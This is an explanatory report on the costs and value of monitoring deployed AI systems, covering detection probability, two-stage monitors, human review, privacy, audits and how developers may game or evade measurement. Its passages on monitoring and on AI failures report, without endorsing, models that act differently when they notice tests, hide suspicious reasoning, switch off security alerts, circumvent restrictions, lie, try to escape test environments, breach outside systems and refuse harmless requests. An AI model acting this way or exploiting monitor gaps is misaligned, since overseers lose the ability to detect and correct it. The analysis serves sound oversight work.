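# How much to spend on monitoring deployed AI when developers react to being measured

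## What does it mean to monitor deployed AI, and why would it change what developers do?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means checking its outputs and actions for harmful behaviour while it is in use. A person may read the transcripts or, as is now common, a second AI model may read them faster. What counts as harmful depends on the system. A shop's chatbot might invent a refund policy. A coding agent, which carries out long tasks by running commands and browsing the web, might try to delete files that nobody asked it to touch.

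Monitoring costs money, and someone has to decide how much to buy. That decision is fairly simple for a smoke alarm, because installing one does not change how fires behave. But the company that makes an AI model (the developer) usually knows when customers, auditors or regulators are counting the model's failures. It can respond by making failures rarer, but it can also find cheaper ways to make the count look good. A sensible monitoring budget therefore depends on how the developer is likely to respond as well as on how good the monitor is.

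### Testing before release and watching in use

Developers already test their models before release, but much is left to monitor afterwards, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-4. Tests happen in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything that real users do. A model may also respond differently to the same instruction on different occasions. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently the rest of the time.

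Models may behave better or worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one might expect noticing a test to improve behavior. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were some help in ranking models but less reliable for estimating how often any one of them would misbehave.

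Monitoring real use can miss problems too. As OpenAI also points out, it covers only the tasks that users bring, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. When a safeguard blocks a bad action, developers can't see what the model would have done next.

Developers use new models inside the company before releasing them, often for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's own agents. It points out that the trouble arose well before outside testers usually receive a finished model, so their tests could not have caught it. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation, which can include a model that only the developer's staff use.

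### Who can see what

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists several places to monitor a deployed AI: the computing hardware, the requests that go into a model, its internal computations, its written reasoning and its outputs. An agent's outputs include tool calls, meaning the commands it runs, the web pages it requests and the messages it sends. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds the messages that agents send to one another.

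The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that many models produce while working towards an answer. It is useful to a monitor because an action alone can be ambiguous. For example, the command that deletes a folder looks the same whether or not the user wanted the folder gone. In the experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions. A system's monitorability is how well an observer can judge it from all this evidence, and it can change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the features monitorability depends on are weakening in new models, some faster than the institute had expected.

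The developer knows the most about how the model works. When it runs the model on its own computers, it can, in principle, look at every item on the list above, but it often knows little about the consequences of the model's use. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model into its own product or work, knows whether a user is a doctor or a child and hears the complaints when something goes wrong. But it knows little about how the model works or what went into its training. Rao and colleagues describe how hard it is to combine what the two know. A developer may not learn how customers use its model unless the deployer tells it, and privacy promises to business customers can get in the way. Employees use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run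 a copy elsewhere, and the developer may see none of that use.

Hired auditors have to negotiate what they can see. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may get source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Earlier visitors had less access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site in all. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

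The new arrangement also has limits, and people disagree about how strict they are. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, a restriction that Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complained about in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The dispute was public by early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the whole assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo did secure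 the right to tell the public what limits it worked under, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. Without that disclosure, nobody could tell whether an auditor who reported no problems had been able to look for them.

Regulators and outside researchers have less direct information. Regulators generally work from incident reports and documents they can legally demand, often after the event. Researchers without a contract rely on developers' publications and public incident databases, such as those of the OECD and the Partnership on AI. Rao and colleagues note that each database applies its own criteria, and participants in their workshops complained that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage.

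People further from the developer can see less of what a deployed AI does. The developer sees the most, but also has the most to lose from what it might find. One workshop participant spoke of incentives to hide "socially useful, but personally disfavorable information."

### What people monitor, and how little they agree on

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in 2025 and 87 papers to sort monitoring into six categories, which cover much more than the search for harm.

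| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A model's answers get worse as the world changes |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily | Downtime, slow responses, missing logs |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | A chatbot flatters users and agrees with their mistakes |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | An agent behaves well only while a monitor is watching |
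| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and terms of use | Customers adapt a model to make child abuse material |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | One group suffers more of the errors than others |

A company could spend heavily on the monitoring in the second row and learn almost nothing about harm, so the claim "We monitor our systems" means little unless the company says which row applies.

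More troubling, practitioners told NIST that they had no standards for judging their monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure or how. The field has no agreed metrics, and it often lacks ground truth, meaning cases in which someone has established what really happened, because such labels arrive late, are expensive or never come. So two developers could each report that their monitor catches 90 per cent of misconduct and mean quite different things.

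The NIST report covers literature only up to June 2025. Monitoring tools have multiplied since, but the gap does not seem to have closed. Bengio and colleagues noted the shortage of shared metrics in November 2025, and in December 2026 UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) still described the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

### Four numbers that describe a monitor

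Coverage is the share of a system's activity that the monitor looks at. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags among those it looks at. The two can come apart completely, which is why monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want auditors to check them as separate claims: an excellent monitor may be missing from half of a company's systems, and a useless one may be running on all of them. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags. The detection probability, written *p*, is the chance that someone catches a given harmful case and does something about it:

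*p* = coverage × recall × share of correct flags that someone follows up

Suppose an AI system takes 1,000 harmful actions in a year. The monitor covers 80 per cent of the system's activity, so it examines 800 of them. Its recall is 75 per cent, so it flags 600 of those. Staff follow up half of the flags, so 300 harmful actions are detected. The detection probability is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is well below any of the three individual rates.

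Of the 700 harms that nobody acted on, the monitor did not check 200, checked but failed to detect another 200, and correctly flagged the remaining 300. A perfect detector would raise *p* only from 30 to 40 per cent, whereas following up every correct flag would raise it to 60 per cent.

People ignore correct flags mostly because false alarms far outnumber them. If the monitor wrongly flags just 1 per cent of the harmless actions it checks, it raises about 8,000 false alarms alongside its 600 correct flags, and a reviewer has to open about fourteen flags on average to find one real harm. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the number of false alarms, but it would usually lower recall too.

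The calculation also assumes that harm is spread evenly over the system's activity. If half of the harmful actions fall in the 20 per cent that nobody watches, *p* drops to about 19 per cent, and the drop would not show up in the monitor's own records. Recall is just as hard to determine from those records, because they contain no flags for the cases the monitor misses. One way to estimate it is to provoke bad behaviour deliberately and check whether the monitor flags it. OpenAI does a version of this with AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. The reliability of the resulting figure depends on how closely the provoked failures resemble natural ones.

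### What the money buys

The most obvious benefit of monitoring is catching harm in time. A flag can stop a payment, block a command or send a case to a human reviewer. The detection value is the loss avoided this way.

Developers also learn what goes wrong by monitoring. OpenAI describes an agent whose user told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched off the alerts. Few people would have thought to test for that in advance. Once developers have seen it happen, they can write a test for it and fix how the model interprets such instructions. Catching one failure may therefore prevent many later ones.

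Monitoring can also deter harm. A developer whose model is caught doing harm stands to lose customers and reputation, and perhaps to pay fines or damages. The total loss is the penalty, *F*. If *F* is $1 million and the chance of detection, *p*, is 30 per cent, each harm costs the developer $300,000 on average, so the developer would gain from preventing it for any amount less than that. Better monitoring raises this figure even before the monitor catches anything. The reaction value is the gain or loss that results from developers changing their conduct. It can be a loss because developers can respond in ways other than preventing harm.

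Drivers react to speed cameras in much the same way. Some slow down on every road, some slow down only near the camera, and some hide their number plates with mud. All three groups stop getting tickets, but only the first drives more safely.

The first driver's reaction is mitigation. The developer spends an amount *e* to make real harm less frequent, for instance by retraining a coding agent to ask before it deletes anything, and the yearly number of harms, *q*, falls.

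In proxy compliance, a developer meets the visible requirement but does less than it should about the harm behind it, like a driver who brakes only for the speed camera. If a customer counts complaints about rude answers, the developer can train the model to be polite while it gives the same wrong advice. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about this and called it Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

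Concealment is spending that makes harm harder to see without making it rarer, like muddying a number plate. A developer might keep fewer logs, or move risky work to systems that the monitor does not cover. Something similar can happen without bad intent. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers use a model's written reasoning as feedback in training, the model may learn to leave the suspicious steps out of its reasoning while still producing the bad output. The developer could then have a cleaner record and believe in good faith that it had fixed the problem.

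These reactions can look identical to whoever pays for the monitoring. Suppose the monitor in the example catches 300 harms in one year and 150 in the next. The developer may have cut the true number from 1,000 to 500, with *p* still at 30 per cent. Or the true number may still be 1,000, and *p* may have fallen to 15 per cent because half of the harms that used to show no longer do. The payer sees 150 in either case, and has to choose how much to spend on monitoring, *m*, without observing *q* directly. That choice will also change *q*, *p* or both. The right *m* depends on the direction of those changes, so the payer may need quite different budgets for two developers even when the monitor and its price are the same.

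## What does it cost to monitor deployed AI?

In the cheapest published case, an automated monitor that checks every conversation adds about 1 per cent to the computing cost of running the model. In early 2025 the figure was above 20 per cent. People also have to build the monitor and decide what to do about the cases it flags, and users lose some time and privacy.

| Cost | What it grows with | Who bears it first |
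|---|---|---|
| Computing | How much text the monitor reads and writes, and how many kinds of harm it looks for | Whoever runs the monitor |
| Storing logs | How much detail the logs hold, and for how long | Developer or deployer |
| Human review | The number of flags, and the expertise that each one needs | Developer or deployer |
| Engineering | How often models, policies and attacks change | Developer or deployer |
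| Delay and mistaken refusals | How many actions wait for a check, and the false-positive rate | Users |
| Loss of privacy | How many conversations the company keeps, and how many people can read them | Users |
| Exposure of secrets | How much outsiders see, and how many outsiders there are | Developer |

### Computing

Most automated monitors are language models, and their computing cost depends on how much text they process. Developers usually give it as a percentage of inference cost, the cost of running the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers calculated the cost from the number of tokens (word fragments) that their monitors would read and write for 1,000 exchanges from the company's chat service. A monitor that writes out its reasoning before it decides costs more because it produces text as well as reading it.

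Constitutional classifiers are monitors that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written set of rules about what its models may help with. Anthropic uses them mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7 per cent to computing costs, and the January 2026 version adds roughly 1 per cent. In separate work from 2025, Anthropic estimated that using a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25 per cent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), notes that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost.

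OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that such reasoning took up to 16 per cent of total computing in some recent launches. If the total covers both the product and its safeguards, safety reasoning added up to about 19 per cent (16/84) to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are.

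Anthropic calculated its 1 per cent figure for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the same monitor would be proportionally more expensive alongside a model that was cheaper to run. The figure also covers a narrow set of harms. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that can run at the same time, each detecting a different type of violation. A company that wants to catch fraud and harassment as well as weapons requests will pay more than 1 per cent, though each addition will probably cost less than 1 per cent if the monitors share some computation.

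Agents are harder to monitor cheaply than chatbots because a single step may look harmless unless the monitor also reads the earlier ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the example of an agent that drafts a phishing email, collects the passwords that victims send back and, at message 68, sends the stolen data to the attacker. One monitor they tested re-reads the whole history at every new message, so by message 68 it would have read 1 + 2 + … + 68 = 2,346 messages, compared with 68 for a monitor that reads each message once. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the reading. Reusing computation from earlier readings can save much of this cost, but long tasks still cost more per message than short ones.

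### A cheap screen and an expensive monitor

Anthropic got from 23.7 per cent to 1 per cent mainly by not using its best monitor on everything. A cheap screen looks at all the traffic and passes the suspicious part to an expensive monitor. If the screen costs *c*₁, the expensive monitor costs *c*₂ and the screen passes on a share *f* of the traffic, then

cost of monitoring = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Suppose the screen costs 1 per cent of inference and passes 2 per cent of traffic to a monitor that costs 50 per cent. The total is 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 2%. Running the expensive monitor on everything would cost 25 times as much.

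Two stages can also cost more than one. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (2024) points out that if most cases are hard, the user pays for the small model and then for the large one anyway. Two stages are cheaper only while *f* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. With the numbers above, that limit is 98 per cent, so there is little danger of losing money. A screen that costs half as much as the monitor saves money only if it passes on less than half the traffic.

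*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports enough about Anthropic's systems to check the formula against them. In their first two-stage system, the screen cost about a third as much as the second model and passed about 10 per cent of traffic to it. If the second model costs 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The screen accounts for 77 per cent of that, which matches the share reported in the paper. Making the second model cheaper would therefore have saved little, so the researchers looked for a cheaper screen.

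They used a probe as the screen. A probe is a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it writes and normally uses once and discards. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, so *c*₁ is practically zero. The new system passed on about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so its cost was about 0.055 units, an eighth of the earlier system's. That again matches the saving they measured.

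Kramár and colleagues built a similar system to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe classifies the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. One version scored better than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The combination can outperform Flash because the two monitors make different mistakes, so the probe's results add information to Flash's.

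A screen can still miss things, and the expensive monitor doesn't check what the screen lets through. The operator can set the screen to flag more, but in the first example, raising *f* from 2 to 10 per cent takes the total from 2 to 6 per cent of inference cost. Kramár and colleagues also found that their low-cost techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

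Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe. The developer and anyone running a model with published weights have that access, but a hospital that rents a closed model over the internet usually does not. If the hospital wants its own monitor, it has to pay for a second language model to read the text, and its costs will be closer to the figures from early 2025.

### Why people become the main expense

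Human review is in effect a third stage, and it costs much more per case. If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day at a computing cost of one cent each, it spends $100,000 a day on computing, and automated monitoring at 1 per cent adds $1,000. If the monitor flags 0.05 per cent of exchanges, the rate at which Anthropic's January 2026 system refused requests in real traffic, reviewers receive 5,000 flags a day. At three minutes per flag and $40 an hour, reviewing them costs $10,000 a day and takes about 31 full-time reviewers. Halving the number of flags would save $5,000 a day, compared with $500 from halving the monitor's computing cost.

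These wages and times are assumptions, but a real security system shows the same pattern. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes software that searches computer logs for intrusions. It received about 422,500 events a day. Simple detectors picked out 4,732 signals, which the system combined into 85 alerts for a language model to judge. Between 42 and 47 alerts a day reached human analysts, including some severe ones that skipped the language model. The model calls cost at most $0.76 a day. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each of 45 alerts, at the same $40 an hour, the analyst's time would cost $300 a day, about 400 times as much.

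Only two or three of those daily alerts were false. The genuine cases alone were enough to fill an analyst's day, whereas in most monitoring false alarms take up much of the reviewers' time.

A chatbot can refuse a flagged request without human review, but a person generally does need to review more serious actions, such as closing a customer's account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it also received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. If a person spent five minutes on each appeal, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 35 people working for half a year. This estimate covers enforcement in general, because the bans include every kind of violation, even use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its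 service.

Hiring more people is not always possible, because some flags need a specialist to review them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, imagine a bank whose agents check new clients. When the monitor flags a rejected client, the reviewer has to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one. They also cite a 71 per cent burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day.

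People also do worse work when they are tired. Anthropic tested how well people and a classifier screened commands from its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Hyrax, the human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier stopped 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed flat, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports. Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in the result, and people who approve commands while doing other work may be less careful than professional reviewers. Still, a gap this large suggests that paying people to approve every action would be a poor use of money.

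Anthropic describes a replacement for the human approver that also uses two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs yes or no as a single token, and the second produces written reasoning only for the actions that the filter flags. This moves most of the work from people to computers. People still handle appeals, unclear cases and checks on the classifier, which take the longest to judge.

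### Delay and mistaken refusals

A monitor that blocks harmful actions has to finish checking each action before it happens, so the user has to wait. In the intrusion-detection study, the simple detectors added 11 millionths of a second per event, while the language models added 0.9 or 6.1 seconds per call, depending on the model. A chatbot user might not notice one such pause. An agent that takes 200 actions and waits for the model each time would take three minutes longer with the faster model and twenty with the slower. If a screen sends only 2 per cent of the actions to the slower model, the delay falls to about 24 seconds.

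The other way to avoid delay is to check actions after they happen, as OpenAI does in some cases. This works when someone can still undo or interrupt the harm, but often there is little time. Pramod and colleagues measured the gap between an agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The gap was typically 10 messages when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and 2 when an attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent read, such as an email. A monitor that reports five messages late would still be in time for many attacks of the first kind, but too late for most of the second.

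Monitors also burden users when they block harmless requests. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 system brought the rate down to 0.05 per cent. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, those figures correspond to 38,000 and 5,000 refusals a day. A student whose chemistry question is refused may simply rephrase it, but a toxicologist whose ordinary work resembles a weapons request may find the service useless.

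### Logs, engineering and upkeep

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, keeping and processing it all would become impractically expensive. Storage alone is unlikely to be the problem for text. A token is about four characters long, so an agent session of 100,000 tokens takes up less than half a megabyte, and a million such sessions would fit on one ordinary disk. The main costs are processing the logs, securing them and combining records that different companies hold. Activations take up far more space than text. For the mid-sized model in the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, storing all the activations from one such session would take about 38 gigabytes, which is a good reason to run probes during the session and discard the activations.

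Engineering costs are largely fixed because a developer has to build the monitor whether it checks a thousand conversations or a billion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors and credits 15 of them with work on monitoring and infrastructure. A large developer can spread those salaries over far more traffic than a small deployer can.

Monitors need further work after they go live. A conventional classifier needs thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI gives this as a reason to use a model that takes the written policy as input, although that model costs more to run. Longer conversations also add expense. Kramár and colleagues found that training probes directly on long inputs cost over ten times as much, so they designed probes that could be trained on short inputs and still work on long ones. Developers may also have to redesign a monitor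 when attackers find a way around it, as Anthropic did when its first classifiers proved vulnerable to requests broken into harmless-looking pieces.

Upkeep includes checking that the monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off blocking for about 50,000 contractors. It also turned off logging of flagged messages, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic later had to run another AI model over the old conversations. Regularly testing the monitor with a known bad request would probably have been much cheaper.

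Companies that postpone this work may pay more for it. In *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026), David Menninger of the research firm ISG says that adding controls to existing AI systems is the biggest governance cost at many companies. This is an analyst's impression, and governance includes more than monitoring. The article ranks the cost of governance as a whole below tokens and licences.

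### Privacy and secrets

Finding harmful conversations requires people or software to read harmless ones too. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and they may say less if they expect their conversations to be read. Storing conversations for later review also creates a risk that employees will misuse them or thieves will steal them.

Developers can reduce the loss of privacy by reading summaries instead of conversations. In Anthropic's Clio, one model extracts the subject of each conversation and leaves out personal details, the system groups similar conversations and drops small groups, and another model checks the summaries for any remaining private information. This makes it possible to study use on a large scale, and *Clio* (2024) includes an analysis of a million conversations from one week in October 2024. Such summaries can still reveal private information,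 and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts it.

The alternative is to leave some conversations out. Clio's samples excluded business customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, and customers whose agreements forbid Anthropic to retain their data. This protected those customers' privacy, but the analysis missed what may be some of the most consequential uses. A developer that promises more privacy will see less, unless it can check conversations automatically without keeping any data.

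Outside auditors need to see some of the information that developers keep secret. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, says that Anthropic gave METR a non-public document for a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. The document included results from Anthropic's internal monitoring. The public version of the risk report lists one appendix only as redacted. Developers have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a competitor could copy a technique and an attacker who knows exactly what triggers a monitor can avoid it. But secrecy can also hide a weak monitor, and the public cannot easily tell which reason applies.

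### What outside audits cost

Prices for outside audits of frontier AI are hard to find, but staffing gives some idea of the scale. The three researchers on the Hugging Face investigation spent at most 18 person-days on site. Red-teamers, who try to break a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, or about one person's working year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that work would cost $174,000, excluding any bounties and the wages of the staff who ran the programme.

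Those sums are small for a company that trains frontier models. The larger burdens on the developer are probably the time its staff spend preparing evidence and the risk that confidential material leaks. Both grow as auditors get more access. An auditor who works inside the company for months will learn far more than one who reads a report, but will also take up more of the engineers' time and see more confidential material.

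### Who pays and who benefits

Developers and deployers pay for most monitoring directly, and their customers pay part of it through higher prices. The benefits reach many other people and companies. If a monitor stops someone from using a chatbot to plan a fraud, the intended victim benefits most, and may never have heard of the chatbot. Other developers also benefit if they learn about a new kind of failure without having to discover it themselves.

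A company has a reason to buy too little monitoring when others bear much of the harm it would prevent. Suppose a better monitor costs $1 million a year and prevents $3 million of harm. If the developer would have borne only $600,000 of that harm, through lost customers and legal claims, it loses $400,000 by buying the monitor, even though society gains $2 million. Competition makes the problem worse, because a rival without the monitor can charge less. Srikumar and Nguyen see signs of this problem among deployers, who they think choose what to monitor based more on engineering budgets than on risk. They suggest that companies watch high-stakes agents closely and only sample the rest. They also suggest that the industry agree on a common log format, which would lower the cost for everyone but which no single company has much reason to pay for.

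The company also ignores some of the harms of monitoring, because users bear most of the loss of privacy and most of the mistaken refusals. A developer that worries about one embarrassing headline may therefore read too many conversations or refuse too many harmless requests. So a company can underspend on reviewers and probes while it collects more private data than it needs.

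## What is monitoring worth if developers do not react to it?

If a developer does not react to being monitored, its model does the same amount of harm whether or not anyone is watching. Monitoring is then worth only what people save by catching that harm, as with a smoke alarm. Few developers are like this, but the case gives a baseline that is fairly easy to calculate. Developers' reactions raise or lower the value of monitoring from that baseline.

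### The value of a catch

The detection value for one year is

detection value = *q* × *H* × *s* × *p*(*m*)

Here *q* is the number of harms in the year, *H* is the average loss per harm, *s* is the share of that loss that catching the harm prevents, and *p*(*m*) is the probability of detecting a harm with a monitoring budget of *m*.

The AI system in the earlier example took 1,000 harmful actions a year, and staff caught 30 per cent of them (*p* = 0.30). If each harm costs $10,000 and catching it saves half of that, detection is worth 1,000 × $10,000 × 0.5 × 0.30 = $1.5 million a year. Each extra percentage point of *p* saves another $50,000 a year, so an improvement is worth buying if it costs less than that per point. Following up every correct flag would double *p*, which would justify spending up to another $1.5 million a year on reviewers. A perfect detector would be worth at most $500,000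 a year.

The share *s* depends largely on speed. Suppose a fraud costs its victims $1,000 an hour for ten hours. Stopping it after one hour saves 90 per cent of the loss, and stopping it after eight hours saves 20 per cent. A fast monitor that catches 40 per cent of such frauds therefore saves more than twice as much as a slow one that catches 80 per cent. When a monitor blocks a harm before it happens, *s* is close to 1. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for agents trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

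Detecting a harm is worth nothing if nobody can act on it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what developers can do when a model in use turns out to be dangerous: block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a capability, prohibit a use, or withdraw the model. These all require the developer to control access, so a developer that has published the model's weights may learn of a harm and have no way to stop it. Corrections can also harm customers who have come to depend on the model, and that harm reduces *s*.

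The formula also assumes that the monitor catches large and small harms equally often. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 harms cost $1,000 each and the last one costs $9 million, so the average is still about $10,000. If the monitor catches 30 per cent of the small harms but misses the large one, it saves about $150,000 a year, a tenth of what the formula gives. When a few disasters cause most of the loss, it is safer to do the calculation separately for them.

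### Diminishing returns

The best budget is the one at which one more dollar of monitoring saves exactly one dollar of loss. In symbols, *q* × *H* × *s* × *p*′(*m*) = 1, where *p*′(*m*) is the increase in detection probability from that extra dollar. The payer comes out ahead by raising the budget to that point, but each dollar beyond it saves less than a dollar.

The first dollars usually buy the most. A cheap monitor catches the blatant cases, and reviewers start with the most suspicious flags. What remains is harder to recognise and costs more to find. Suppose that *p* can never exceed 80 per cent, and that each additional $250,000 halves the distance to that ceiling:

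| Yearly spending | Detection probability | Loss avoided by the last $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 40% | $2,000,000 |
| $500,000 | 60% | $1,000,000 |
| $750,000 | 70% | $500,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 75% | $250,000 |
| $1,250,000 | 77.5% | $125,000 |

The fourth step only breaks even, and the best budget on this curve is about $870,000. At that budget more than a quarter of the harms still go uncaught, but catching more of them would cost more than it saved. On this curve, each doubling of the cost per harm doubles every figure in the last column but raises the best budget by only one step of $250,000.

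Real curves may be flat at the start, because the monitor has to be built and reviewers trained before any harm is caught. The payer then has to check that the total saving exceeds the total cost, as well as that the last dollar spent saves at least a dollar. A small deployer with ten such harms a year could save at most $50,000 by catching all of them, which would hardly pay for one engineer. It would do better to buy a monitor from someone else, or to keep the AI system away from tasks where it could do harm.

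### How many interactions to check

To use the formula, the payer needs a rough estimate of *q*, and checking a sample of interactions may be the only way to get one. Rare harms require large samples. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 interactions, a random sample of *n* interactions has a (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ chance of missing it. Getting that chance below 5 per cent takes a sample of about 300,000. A sample of 100,000 has only a 63 per cent chance of including the behaviour at least once.

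Dividing 3 by the rate of harm gives roughly the number of interactions a perfect monitor must check to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one harm. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is 300,000 interactions, or about 375,000 if the monitor has 80 per cent recall. The shortcut also works in reverse. If someone checks 1,000 interactions and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 300,000 harms a year on a service with 100 million annual interactions.

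Some of the behaviours developers worry about are even rarer than one in 100,000. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's own monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing one example, an outsider would have to check at least 30,000 responses for the first behaviour and at least 1.5 million for the second.

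An observer who sees a behaviour once learns little about how common it is. Estimating its rate to within about 20 per cent takes roughly 100 examples. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 interactions, the observer must check about 10 million interactions to find that many, and do so again later to find out whether the rate has changed.

A large sample can still miss a problem if it leaves out the place where the problem occurs. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. In August staff came across that set while preparing material for METR and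 found a fourth incident in it, from January, which a more careful check of the original transcripts would not have found.

Sampling is also a poor way to catch harms as they happen. If a system has 100 million interactions a year and one in every 100,000 causes harm, there are 1,000 harms a year. A sample of 300,000 interactions will contain only about three of them, which is probably enough to show that the problem exists. Catching most of the harms requires monitoring most of the traffic, and false alarms then become the main difficulty.

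### When false alarms outnumber real ones

Suppose an automated monitor checks all 100 million interactions with 80 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful interactions and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in 126 is genuine. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes about 8,400 hours. For half of the flags to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0008 per cent.

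At the $40 an hour assumed earlier, the review costs $336,000, or $420 for each harm caught. That is still worth paying if catching a harm saves $5,000, as in the example above, but not if the harm is a rude answer that causes $20 worth of annoyance.

The average cost per catch can mislead, though. Suppose the operator makes the monitor more sensitive, which raises recall to 90 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.5 per cent. The average cost of review rises to about $1,860 per catch, still well below $5,000. But the change adds only 100 catches, along with 400,000 false alarms, so each additional catch costs about $13,300. That is well above $5,000, so the operator should not have made the change.

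A second automated stage can reduce reviewers' work. If it discards 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the genuine flags, reviewers read about 1,720 flags instead of 100,800, which takes about 143 hours. This saves $330,000 in wages but loses 80 catches worth $5,000 each, or $400,000, so with these numbers the second stage does more harm than good. It would be worth having if it kept 95 per cent of the genuine flags. It also helps if there are too few reviewers, or if reviewers stop paying attention when they see 125 false alarms for every real case.

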